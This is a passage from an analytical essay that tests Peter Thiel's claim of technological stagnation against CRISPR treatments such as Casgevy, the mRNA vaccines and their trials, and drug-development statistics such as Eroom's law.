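The first approved CRISPR treatment is Casgevy, which the American company Vertex developed with CRISPR Therapeutics, which Charpentier co-founded. Britain authorised it in November 2023, and the FDA followed about three weeks later. It treats sickle cell disease, in which a mutation in the gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes red blood cells stiff and crescent-shaped. These cells block small blood vessels, which causes episodes of severe pain, damages organs and shortens lives.

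Casgevy leaves the sickle mutation in place. Babies in the womb make a different form of haemoglobin, fetal haemoglobin, which the mutation does not affect. After birth, a gene called BCL11A largely shuts off its production. According to the review *CRISPR Technology*, technicians take blood-forming stem cells from the patient and use CRISPR to disrupt the stretch of DNA that keeps BCL11A active in developing red cells. The edited cells then make fetal haemoglobin again. The treatment relies on the cell's error-prone repair of cut DNA, and CRISPR is best at this kind of edit.

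According to the FDA, researchers had treated 44 patients in the main trial, all of whom had suffered at least two severe sickle cell crises in each of the previous two years. Of the 31 followed for long enough, 29 (93.5 percent) went at least 12 months in a row without a severe crisis. Frangoul, Locatelli and colleagues report 97 percent in *Exagamglogene autotemcel for severe sickle cell disease* (2024) because they counted 30 patients rather than 31.

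Some patients did have crises at other times. *Clinical data comparison for FDA-approved gene therapies in sickle cell disease* reports that 37 of 43 had none at any point during follow-up, which ranged from less than a month to nearly four years. *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* summarises a later analysis of 46 patients, which found that about 90 percent were free of crises.

The trial had no comparison group, which would ruin an Alzheimer's trial but matters much less here. Before treatment, these patients had about four severe crises a year. If crises occur at random, only about three of 31 untreated people with that average would have a 12-month stretch without one in two years. Even at two crises a year, the minimum for joining the trial, only about 13 would. In the trial, 29 did, far more than luck or natural improvement could produce. The FDA accepted this evidence, so the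 double-blind requirement that Thiel wants to abolish did not delay the first CRISPR treatment.

Newer conventional drugs for the disease have done badly by comparison. *Drug development for sickle cell disease* reports that crizanlizumab did no better than placebo in its phase 3 trial, and that Pfizer withdrew voxelotor after patients in trials died.

A better comparison is Lyfgenia, which the FDA approved for sickle cell disease on the same day as Casgevy. It uses a modified virus to add a working haemoglobin gene, a technique older than CRISPR. In its trial, 28 of 32 patients had no crises between six and 18 months after treatment. Some patients treated with Lyfgenia have developed blood cancer, and no cancers occurred in the Casgevy trial, so CRISPR may be the safer method. But patients would have had a one-off genetic treatment in December 2023 even if nobody had discovered CRISPR.

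### Chemotherapy, months of care and the price

Patients first spend days at a hospital while a machine filters stem cells from their blood. In the trial they typically needed two rounds, and one patient needed six. Editing and testing the cells can take up to six months. Patients then have high-dose chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow, receive the edited cells through a drip, and stay in hospital for another four to six weeks. The median recovery time was 27 days for white blood cells and 35 days for platelets, which help blood clot.

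Most of the known risk comes from the chemotherapy. One patient in the trial died of Covid-19 about nine months after treatment, and the chemotherapy drug had damaged the patient's already diseased lungs, according to AJMC (2024). The drug can also cause infertility, a serious drawback that a commentary on Universimed raises along with the cost. The sickest patients may not tolerate the treatment. *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease* notes that the trials enrolled only people aged 12 to 35 without advanced organ damage.

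Vertex set the American list price at $2.2 million. CRISPR Therapeutics reported revenue of $116 million in 2025 from 64 infusions, or about $1.8 million each.

Base editing does not remove the need for chemotherapy. In *Base Editing of HBG1 and HBG2 Promoters for Sickle Cell Disease* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), researchers edited the control regions of two fetal haemoglobin genes in patients' stem cells. This too works around the sickle cell mutation, because standard base editors cannot make the letter change that would reverse it.

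### Editing inside the body

If doctors could edit cells inside the body, patients could avoid both the chemotherapy and the stem cell transplant. In most current attempts, researchers pack the guide and genetic instructions for making the editing enzyme into tiny particles of fat, then put them into the bloodstream through a drip. The liver absorbs most of these particles, so nearly all the leading treatments target genes in liver cells.

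The most striking case is KJ Muldoon, a baby born in Philadelphia in August 2024. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half the babies who have it. Doctors and researchers designed a base editor for his mutation. The FDA approved its use in one week, and he received the first of three doses in February 2025. After treatment, he could eat more protein, needed half as much of one of his medicines, and went home in June.

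His doctors do not call the treatment a cure. They judged a liver biopsy too risky, so nobody knows how many of his cells the treatment changed. One patient without a comparison is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, but the case is much stronger evidence of how quickly researchers can now work, because they developed a custom treatment in about six months. An article in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* presents the case as a possible blueprint for diseases with a single known patient, and another describes new FDA plans for testing personalised therapies.

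The treatment closest to approval is lonvo-z, from the American company Intellia. It disables a liver gene in people with hereditary angioedema, a rare disorder whose attacks of swelling can block the airway. In a double-blind phase 3 trial, Cohn, Gurugama and Longhurst (2026) randomly assigned 80 patients in a 2:1 ratio to a single infusion of the drug or placebo. They reported in *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran* that patients on the drug had 87 percent fewer attacks over the following months, with a median of 0.26 a month against 2.10 on placebo. The FDA is due to decide by 10 March 2027.

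This is an excellent result, but patients already had good drugs. Lanadelumab, an injection the FDA approved in 2018, also reduced attacks by 87 percent in its own trial when patients took it every two weeks. The main advantage of lonvo-z is that it frees patients from regular injections, but the change it makes is irreversible. Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026) reports that the effect has lasted in patients followed for four years, but that the safety data cover few people. Only about 53 people received the drug in the phase 3 trial, and a trial of that size has about a one-in-three chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 50.

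Rarer harms have already appeared. Intellia's other main treatment, nex-z, is for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a protein forms deposits in the heart and nerves. It disables the gene for that protein. In October 2025, after more than 450 people had received nex-z in two phase 3 trials, a man in his eighties developed severe liver damage and died the following month. The FDA halted both trials, then let the smaller one resume in January 2026 with closer liver monitoring. In 2024, another company, Verve, stopped giving patients its first base editor for high cholesterol after one patient's liver enzymes rose and platelets fell. Verve blamed the fat particle that carried the editor, and changed it. In early results, the new version lowered harmful cholesterol by about half in the four patients on the highest dose then tested.

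The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics CTX310 cuts triglycerides 63% in Phase 1b data* (2026) describes a similar one-off treatment for people with dangerously high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The result comes from only ten patients, and lower triglycerides may or may not lead to fewer heart attacks or other illnesses. Still, heart disease kills more people than any other illness, so these small trials matter more for the future of CRISPR than another rare-disease approval would.

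### How many people CRISPR has reached

As of late 2026, Casgevy is the only CRISPR treatment that US or European regulators have approved. It treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, a related disorder in which people make too little haemoglobin and may need blood transfusions for life.

| Reach of approved CRISPR treatments | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treatments | 1 |
| Diseases | 2 |
| Countries | 39 |
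| Eligible people aged 12 and over | Over 60,000 |
| People who have started the process | Over 750 |
| People who have received edited cells | About 200 |

The number of countries comes from an August report by CRISPR Therapeutics (2026), and the number of eligible people from the company's May report. Wilder (2026), in *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, gives the last two figures but says the 200 infusions took place in a single quarter. That can't be right, because the quarter's revenue of $99 million would pay for only about 55. But 200 makes sense as the total since launch. CRISPR Therapeutics (2025) had counted 39 infusions by the autumn of 2025, another 30 followed by the end of that year, and revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would cover roughly 120 more.

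So about one eligible person in 300 has received the treatment. The pace is picking up, and regulators have begun to include younger children. The FDA (2026) extended approval to children aged two and over in July, and *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) reports that Britain lowered its minimum age from 12 to five in November. But nearly eight million people worldwide have sickle cell disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals can carry out a stem cell transplant.

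More people have received CRISPR treatments in trials than have received Casgevy, the approved treatment, outside them. Nex-z alone was given to more than twice as many. Companies are also testing CRISPR-edited immune cells against cancer and autoimmune disease, and surgeons have transplanted kidneys from pigs with CRISPR-edited genes. Even a generous count of everyone treated would come to a few thousand people at most.

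### A laboratory tool and a medicine

CRISPR's effect on research has been much larger. Making a mouse that lacked a particular gene used to take a year or more, and with CRISPR it takes a few months or less. Scientists can also disable nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes in a single experiment, one gene in each cell, and see which cells die. In 2019 several teams used this method to find that certain tumours depend on the gene WRN, which most healthy cells can do without. Drugs that block the WRN protein were in clinical trials by 2023.

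These drugs would be ordinary pills, and no list of CRISPR treatments would include them. A count of 200 patients therefore understates what the technology may eventually do for health. But faster experiments help patients only if they lead to a treatment that works. Alzheimer's researchers have used gene-edited cells and animals for more than a decade, and the disease is still very hard to treat. Someone who cites the number of laboratories using CRISPR as proof of medical progress has shown only that researchers have better tools, and Thiel could accept that while still asking where the cures are.

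### Rare diseases and regulation

A defender of Thiel can point out that the first CRISPR medicine costs $2 million and treats a disease that is rare in the United States. This fits Thiel's suspicion that cost keeps the FDA from approving widely used drugs, since the agency could still approve an expensive treatment for a few thousand people.

American law does favour such treatments. Since 1983 companies have received tax credits and seven years of protection from competitors for drugs against diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. About 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease, so Casgevy qualified, and the FDA also included it in several programmes meant to speed approval.

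But biology explains the pattern at least as well. Some diseases come from one faulty gene, which a single edit can fix or bypass, and most of these diseases are rare. Common illnesses such as Alzheimer's usually involve many genes along with age and habits, so there is no single gene to fix. An irreversible treatment with unknown long-term risks also makes more sense for someone who faces an early death than for someone with mildly raised blood pressure. Companies would probably have started with rare, severe diseases whatever the rules were.

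The main obstacle to Casgevy's use in the United States so far has been the treatment itself, rather than the FDA or insurance. Patients need chemotherapy and months of preparation in specialised hospitals. According to CRISPR Therapeutics, the FDA approved Casgevy for young children 53 days after the application. About 90 percent of American patients had insurance coverage for it by the end of 2025.

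A treatment can also stall because the disease is rare, even if no regulator blocks it. In 2022 the company Editas stopped enrolling patients in a trial of CRISPR for an inherited form of blindness after treating 14 people. Some of them could see better, but Editas estimated that only about 300 Americans had the mutation, and it did not want to continue without a partner.

A successful CRISPR treatment for a common condition would allow a better test of Thiel's suspicion. CRISPR Therapeutics has FDA permission to try editing in people whose high blood pressure does not respond to drugs. If such a treatment worked safely in large trials and the agency still refused it, or approved it only for a tiny group, Thiel would have good evidence. So far the FDA has let the early trials go ahead, so CRISPR gives his explanation little support.

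### Which version of the thesis CRISPR contradicts

CRISPR contradicts the strong version of Thiel's thesis, that nothing much has happened outside computing since about 1970. Doctors can now rewrite a gene in a living person, which they could not do in 1970, and people who used to go to hospital several times a year with unbearable pain have stopped going. Few patients have been treated, but even one such treatment is enough to contradict the strong version.

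CRISPR does not refute the careful version of Thiel's thesis, that progress has been slower than before. It has so far saved far fewer lives than the antibiotics and vaccines of the earlier period. But fourteen years is early to judge. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and by mid-1942 American manufacturers had made only enough to treat about ten people. Two years later they were supplying it to the armies in Normandy. CRISPR could spread similarly if editing inside the body proves safe enough for common diseases, but it still needs years of safety data, whereas penicillin mainly needed better factories.

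## mRNA vaccines as a counterexample

A few thousand people have so far received CRISPR treatments, while well over a billion have had an mRNA vaccine. Governments authorised the first mRNA vaccines less than a year after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19. Few medical inventions since 1970 look so much like the fast, visible progress that Thiel says has become rare.

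Thiel partly accepts this counterexample, so critics are wrong to say he ignores the vaccines. In October 2022 he told the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, that they were an "impressive breakthrough in biotech" and that their inventors should have a ticker-tape parade. He thought a parade would make people uneasy by reminding them of gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan. Such research can make viruses more infectious or dangerous. This fits his theory that people slowed science down out of fear. A simpler explanation for the unease is that the vaccines had become a party-political issue. Thiel had noticed this himself in an earlier Hoover interview, where he complained of a sudden turn from distrusting a "Trump vaccine" to wanting everyone vaccinated. He didn't explain in either conversation how such a large success fits his view of medicine.

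### How the vaccines work

When a cell needs a protein, it copies the relevant gene into messenger RNA, or mRNA. The cell uses the copy to build the protein and soon destroys the copy. An mRNA vaccine supplies the mRNA from outside. The Covid-19 mRNA vaccines carry the instructions for the spike, a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. For a few days after the injection, some of the person's cells make spikes, and the immune system learns to recognise them. The vaccines contain no virus and don't change the person's DNA.

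Developers can make a new mRNA vaccine by changing only the sequence, which is the technology's great attraction. Makers of older vaccines usually have to grow a virus or protein in eggs or cells, and each virus or protein behaves differently.

Researchers had to solve two problems first. One was that cells treat RNA from outside as a sign of infection. Sensors in immune cells detect it and set off inflammation, and the body then makes little of the intended protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found a way around this by replacing uridine, one of RNA's four chemical letters, with a slightly different natural version called pseudouridine. According to *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines*, the change made the sensors react less and the cells produce more protein. Both of the main Covid-19 vaccines use a close relative of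 pseudouridine.

The other problem was delivery, because enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare RNA and little of it gets into cells unaided. Researchers solved this by packing it into tiny particles of fat, like those that now carry CRISPR into the liver. A cell swallows the particle in a small bubble, which becomes acidic. The acid gives one of the particle's fats a positive charge, so it pairs with negatively charged fats in the bubble's wall. *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development* explains that these pairs are cone-shaped and do not fit into a flat wall, so the wall breaks open and the mRNA escapes. In 2018, Onpattro, which carries a different kind of RNA, became the first approved drug to use such particles.

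### From mice in 1990 to the vaccines of 2020

Scientists discovered mRNA in 1961 and learned to make it to order in a laboratory in 1984. In 1989 Robert Malone and colleagues used fats to get it into cultured cells. *RNA Vaccines against Infectious Diseases* recounts that a year later Jon Wolff's team injected it into the muscles of mice, and the mice made the protein it encoded. The first mRNA vaccine experiment was in 1993, when mice that received mRNA for an influenza protein developed immune cells against the virus.

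So the basic idea worked in animals 27 years before a product was on the market. Human trials began in the 2000s, first against skin cancer, but none led to an approved vaccine before Covid-19. In a talk printed in *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025), Karikó credited hundreds of scientists and counted 60 years from the discovery of mRNA to the first approved product. The vaccines therefore took eleven months or 60 years to develop, depending on the starting point.

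Karikó's career supports Thiel's complaint about peer review at least as well as any other case he could cite. She repeatedly failed to win grants for work on mRNA, and her university demoted her in 1995. Nature rejected the 2005 paper for which she and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023. It is unknown how much these setbacks delayed the field, because the delivery problem also held it back. Public money also paid for important parts of the work. Government scientists helped work out how to lock the coronavirus spike into the shape that provokes the best antibodies, and designed the Moderna vaccine with the company.

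### The two large trials

The American company Pfizer and the German firm BioNTech developed one vaccine, and Moderna, a young American company, developed the other. The companies tested both vaccines in large randomised trials against placebo. The trials were observer-blind, which means double-blind except that the staff who prepared the injections knew which participants got the vaccine. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, Pfizer used 152 sites around the world and gave the two doses 21 days apart.

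| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine | 8 | 11 |
| Covid-19 cases, placebo | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |
| Plausible range | 90.3–97.6% | 89.3–96.8% |
| Severe cases, vaccine v placebo | 1 v 9 | 0 v 30 |

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the risk of disease. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports that 8 of the 17,411 people given Pfizer's vaccine fell ill, or 0.046 percent, compared with 162 of 17,511 on placebo, or 0.925 percent. The vaccinated group's risk was about 5 percent of the placebo group's, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 95 percent. Moderna's two groups were almost equal in size, so its efficacy can be calculated from the case counts alone. Dividing the 11 cases in the vaccinated group by the 185 in the placebo group and subtracting the result from one gives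 about 94 percent.

The Pfizer trial counted cases over only about two months, during which few people in either group had time to catch the virus. In that period the vaccine reduced the absolute risk of Covid-19 by 0.88 percentage points, or one case prevented for about every 114 people vaccinated. Opponents of the vaccines often quoted figures like this, but the absolute benefit would be larger over a longer period or in a worse outbreak. This makes the relative figure more useful here than in the Alzheimer's trials, where a large percentage could represent a small effect.

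Many volunteers probably guessed whether they had received the vaccine or the placebo. *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer* reports that 21.6 percent of vaccinated people in the Moderna trial had strong reactions, compared with 4.4 percent on placebo. People who thought they were protected might have been slower to get a cough tested or taken more risks. But neither is likely to account for the difference between 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, especially as all 30 severe cases were in the placebo group.

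A third mRNA vaccine shows why these trials were worth the wait. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* reports that the vaccine from CureVac, a German company, had an efficacy of 48.2 percent in a large trial. CureVac had not used Karikó and Weissman's chemical change, but that may not fully explain the result, because the company also chose a lower dose and tested the vaccine when more variants were circulating. The vaccine had looked safe, and the European Union had agreed to buy up to 405 million doses. If regulators had required only evidence of safety, as Thiel proposes for drugs, Europe might have given millions of people a vaccine about half as effective as the alternatives.

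### Fading protection and rare harms

The trials were too short to show how long protection lasts. According to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a long blinded comparison became impossible because the companies offered the vaccines to the placebo groups once regulators had authorised them. Pfizer's follow-up still found that efficacy fell from 96 percent in the first two months to 84 percent after four months. The Omicron variant, which appeared in late 2021, infected vaccinated people much more easily. Protection against severe illness and death lasted longer than protection against infection.

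The trials were also too small to find the most important rare harm, an inflammation of the heart muscle called myocarditis. Among American males aged 12 to 24, doctors reported it after roughly one in 10,000 to 20,000 second doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Most patients recovered quickly. The benefit of vaccination was far larger than any such risk for an unvaccinated man of 70 in early 2021, but the two were much closer for a healthy boy who had already had Covid-19.

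By 2024 nearly everyone had some immunity. *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate* (Riedmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) called it unclear for whom vaccination was still justified. That is a reasonable question about later doses, but it doesn't reduce the value of the first ones.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread in 185 countries to recorded deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. From the difference, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in one year. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number.

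In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford and three colleagues published a far lower estimate in JAMA Health Forum. They put the number of deaths prevented worldwide over nearly four years at 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million.

Watson and colleagues also counted people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus, while Ioannidis and colleagues counted only the protection of the vaccinated person. The latter multiplied the number of people likely to be infected by the share of them who would die and by the share of those deaths that a vaccine prevents. Because the estimates are multiplied, small differences in each can produce a large difference in the result. If 60 percent of a million unvaccinated old people would catch the virus, 2 percent of those infected would die and the vaccine prevents 90 percent of the deaths, vaccinating them saves 10,800 lives.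 If the figures are 40, 1 and 75 percent, it saves 3,000.

Watson and colleagues' estimate is probably too high. It assumes that 31.4 million people would have died in the year they studied if there had been no vaccines, about seven times the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in 2020. The Delta variant, which spread in 2021, was more dangerous, but people and governments would surely have become more cautious as deaths mounted. The lower estimate looks too low, because vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in 12 countries alone by November 2021, according to *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without vaccines, but it seems likely that they prevented several million deaths.

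| Estimate | Place | Period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | 185 countries | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | 185 countries | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
| *Evaluation of Effectiveness* | 12 countries | To November 2021 | Over 1.5 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | World | 2020 to 2024 | 2.5 million |

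All these figures cover every kind of Covid-19 vaccine. Much of the world received vaccines from AstraZeneca or from the Chinese companies Sinovac and Sinopharm, none of which use mRNA. In a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Pfizer CEO Floats ‘Warp Speed’ Nobel Prize for Trump*, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, credited the American vaccine programme and mRNA with saving more than 14 million lives, about the same as Watson and colleagues' total for all vaccines.

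The data company Airfinity divided the higher total of 19.8 million deaths prevented among the vaccine brands and attributed about 7.6 million, or nearly two-fifths, to Pfizer and Moderna. The same share of Ioannidis's estimate would be about one million. US estimates can serve as a check because nearly all doses there were mRNA. Sah, Vilches and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* that vaccines had prevented over two million US deaths by March 2022. That figure is probably too high as well, since it implies that without vaccines the virus would have killed close to 0.9 percent of all Americans in 16 months.

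Even one million lives is a great achievement, and far more than CRISPR has saved, but older vaccines have saved more. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 other diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, or about three million a year. The measles vaccine, which Americans first received in 1963, prevented 61 percent of those deaths. It has had decades longer than the mRNA vaccines to save lives, but a defender of Thiel could fairly say that medicine still relies heavily on inventions from before 1970.

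### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US government settled on a design two days later, so nearly all the time after that went into testing and manufacturing.

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer injected (Moderna) | 16 March | 65 |
| Both phase 3 trials begin | 27 July | 198 |
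| Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| First dose outside a trial | 8 December | 332 |
| FDA authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 11 December | 335 |
| FDA authorises the Moderna vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

*An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* puts the first injection 64 days after the sequence became available, instead of 65. The difference depends on which date is used for the sequence's availability. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. The measles vaccine took about nine years from the isolation of the virus.

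Operation Warp Speed, the American effort, removed several obstacles. The economist Alex Tabarrok helped persuade the Trump administration to pay companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. According to Econlib, the government also promised to buy the doses even if the virus went away, and the FDA departed from its usual procedures. Moderna received nearly $2.5 billion for development and doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if its vaccine succeeded.

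The companies also overlapped the phases of testing. Moderna began phase 2 in late May, ten weeks after the first phase 1 injection, and phase 3 two months later. Pfizer and BioNTech wrote a single plan for all three phases and began testing under it on 29 April, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. Companies normally finish one phase, study the results and raise more money before they start the next. Overlapping them wastes a lot of money if the vaccine fails, but the volunteers still go through the same tests.

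This is good evidence for Thiel's view that institutions can hold technology back. Once governments wanted a vaccine badly enough, they cut months of waiting. The FDA took 21 days to decide on Pfizer's application, when an ordinary review takes most of a year. Joseph Grogan, Trump's former domestic policy adviser, called the programme "a victory for deregulation" in *How the White House Followed the Science to Enable a Quick Vaccine* (2020). But public spending mattered at least as much. The government took on a financial risk that private companies normally bear, which is a different remedy from the one Thiel suggests when he blames the FDA. The programme also weakens his claim that the American government could no longer do something like Apollo.

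The trials caused little of the delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result 105 days after the start of phase 3, and doses remained scarce for months after that. Skipping the trial would have sped up vaccination by three and a half months at most, and fewer people might have trusted the vaccine.

The emergency also made the trials quick. Because the virus was widespread, 170 cases appeared among Pfizer's volunteers within months. An Alzheimer's trial takes 18 months because patients decline slowly. Copying Warp Speed and its purchase guarantees for Alzheimer's might put more drugs into trials at once, but each trial would still take about as long.

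mRNA also does not fully explain the speed, because other types of vaccine were developed about as quickly. The Chinese company CanSino, which used a harmless virus to carry the spike gene, started enrolling volunteers on the same day that Moderna gave its first injection. Sinopharm's vaccine used whole killed virus, as the 1955 polio vaccine did, and the United Arab Emirates approved it two days before the FDA authorised Pfizer's. The two mRNA vaccines were more effective than Sinopharm's, which had an efficacy of about 78 percent.

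Thiel told a conference that "you would not be able to invent the polio vaccine today" and blamed the FDA's rules, Fortune (2015) reported. But the polio vaccine also had to pass a double-blind trial. In 1954 researchers randomly assigned about 400,000 American children to vaccine or placebo, roughly nine times as many people as Pfizer enrolled in its Covid-19 vaccine trial. Regulators did license the polio vaccine quickly, within hours of the results. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, then turned out to contain live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Five years after Thiel's remark, scientists invented a vaccine against Covid-19, a new disease, tested it properly and had it authorised in less than a year.

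### Funding cuts and a flu vaccine

The American government then began cutting its funding for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for a Moderna vaccine against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August the department announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in the announcement that the vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. The department let a few projects in their final stages finish and left other uses of mRNA alone.

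Kennedy was right that protection against infection fades, but protection against severe illness is the main reason to vaccinate. He proposed spending the money on other methods, including whole-virus vaccines, which had done worse against Covid-19 in trials. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Syra Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. RWJF's *Operation Warp Speed Was Miraculous* (2025) noted that Trump himself had boasted in 2020 of a "gold standard vaccine" made in under nine months.

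These cuts are better evidence than anything the FDA did in 2020 that fear can hold back a technology. But the health secretary of a president Thiel had supported made them, and they came half a century after the slowdown Thiel wants to explain.

The FDA also wavered over Moderna's flu vaccine. In February 2026 it took the rare step of refusing to review the application, according to Drug Development & Delivery's *FDA Approves the First Ever mRNA Flu Vaccine From Moderna*. It objected that Moderna had compared the vaccine with a standard flu shot, although doctors recommend a stronger one for older people. The agency soon reversed that decision, and in August it approved the vaccine for people aged 50 and over. For those over 64, the approval is conditional on another study.

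American Pharmaceutical Review's *Moderna Wins FDA Approval for First mRNA Flu Vaccine mFLUSIVA* describes a randomised trial of 40,805 adults in 11 countries. Those who had the mRNA vaccine caught flu about 27 percent less often than those who had the standard shot, but had more side effects. This is a useful improvement on an old product, but much less dramatic than the Covid-19 results. Other projects have failed. In 2025 Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common cause of birth defects, did not prevent infection in a large trial. BioSpace reported that the company dropped three vaccine candidates that November.

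### A vaccine against melanoma

The most important new result is in cancer, where Thiel told the Hoover Institution in 2022 that there had been very little progress. Moderna and Merck tailor a vaccine called intismeran to each patient. They compare the tumour's genes with the patient's healthy ones and choose up to 34 mutations that produce abnormal proteins. The mRNA encodes pieces of those proteins, so the immune system learns to attack cells containing them. Patients also receive Keytruda, an existing drug that releases a natural brake on immune cells.

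The companies tested the combination on 1,137 people after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone received Keytruda. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, and the rest received a placebo. The trial was double-blind, according to Consultant360's *Intismeran Autogene mRNA Therapy Plus Pembrolizumab Meets Phase 3 Endpoints* (2026).

The detailed results came out in October 2026. After two years, 82.2 percent of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70 percent of the others (Steinzor 2026, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*). Doctors would therefore have to vaccinate about eight patients to prevent one recurrence or death within two years. The groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still having their injections, and then the vaccinated group did better,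 as one would expect if the immune response takes time to develop. Serious side effects were about equally common in both groups.

An earlier trial had found a 49 percent lower risk of recurrence or death, compared with 42 percent in the new one. BioSpace's *Moderna, Merck Show Long-Term Survival for mRNA-Keytruda Combo* notes that patients and doctors in the earlier trial knew who had received the vaccine. That trial was also small. The ASCO Post (2026) gives a plausible range of 11 to 71 percent for the reduction it found, so chance could easily explain the difference. The new trial, which was larger and blinded, narrowed the range to 25 to 55 percent.

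Investors had hoped for more, and Moderna's shares fell by 21 percent. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets wondered whether immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well for less money, and others warned against assuming that the vaccine would work on other tumours. As of October the companies were still discussing approval with regulators. It is too early to know whether the vaccinated patients will live longer, because most people in both groups are still alive.

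## Drug approvals, death rates and life expectancy

People brought Alzheimer's disease, CRISPR and the mRNA vaccines into this argument because the examples supported their side. Statistics about medicine as a whole leave less room for such selection, although someone still has to choose what to count. They give Thiel's thesis mixed support. Drug companies now get far fewer new drugs for their money than they used to, but death rates have fallen about as fast since 1970 as they did before.

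### Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, a dollar of research in 2010 produced about a hundredth as many new drugs as a dollar in 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

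In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that new drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending per drug kept growing.

Thiel cited Eroom's law in *Zero to One*, his 2014 book on start-ups, and it is probably the best single statistic for his view of medicine. But drugs per dollar were already falling steeply in the 1950s and 1960s, when he thinks society was advancing on many fronts. Scannell sees a case for calling roughly the same years, 1940 to 1970, a golden age of medical innovation. If research productivity could fall steeply during a golden age, it is a poor guide to how fast medicine was improving.

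### Why each new drug costs more

Scannell puts most weight on the success of older drugs. When a drug's patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price and work just as well. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. A new antidepressant therefore has to compete with several good, cheap ones. Companies turn instead to diseases on which research has usually failed, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. This makes research less productive, but it doesn't leave patients worse off, because they still have the old drugs.

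The diseases that remain also tend to be hard to study in a laboratory. An antibiotic that cures a bacterial infection in mice will often cure it in people. Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers engineer them to produce human amyloid, but treatments that help these mice have repeatedly failed in people. Scannell argues that a laboratory model that ranks drugs correctly is worth more than the ability to test a hundred times as many drugs. Companies have little reason to pay for better models, because rivals can copy a new approach once a trial proves that it works.

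Scannell's 2012 paper also blamed cautious regulators, which is closer to Thiel's explanation. Most of the money does go to trials. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor, cites a government estimate that the three phases of human testing account for about 68 percent of direct costs, against 7 percent for the laboratory work before them. It also quotes the co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost $500,000. Some of that increase is surely waste, but some pays for better treatment of volunteers, since doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that nobody would accept today.

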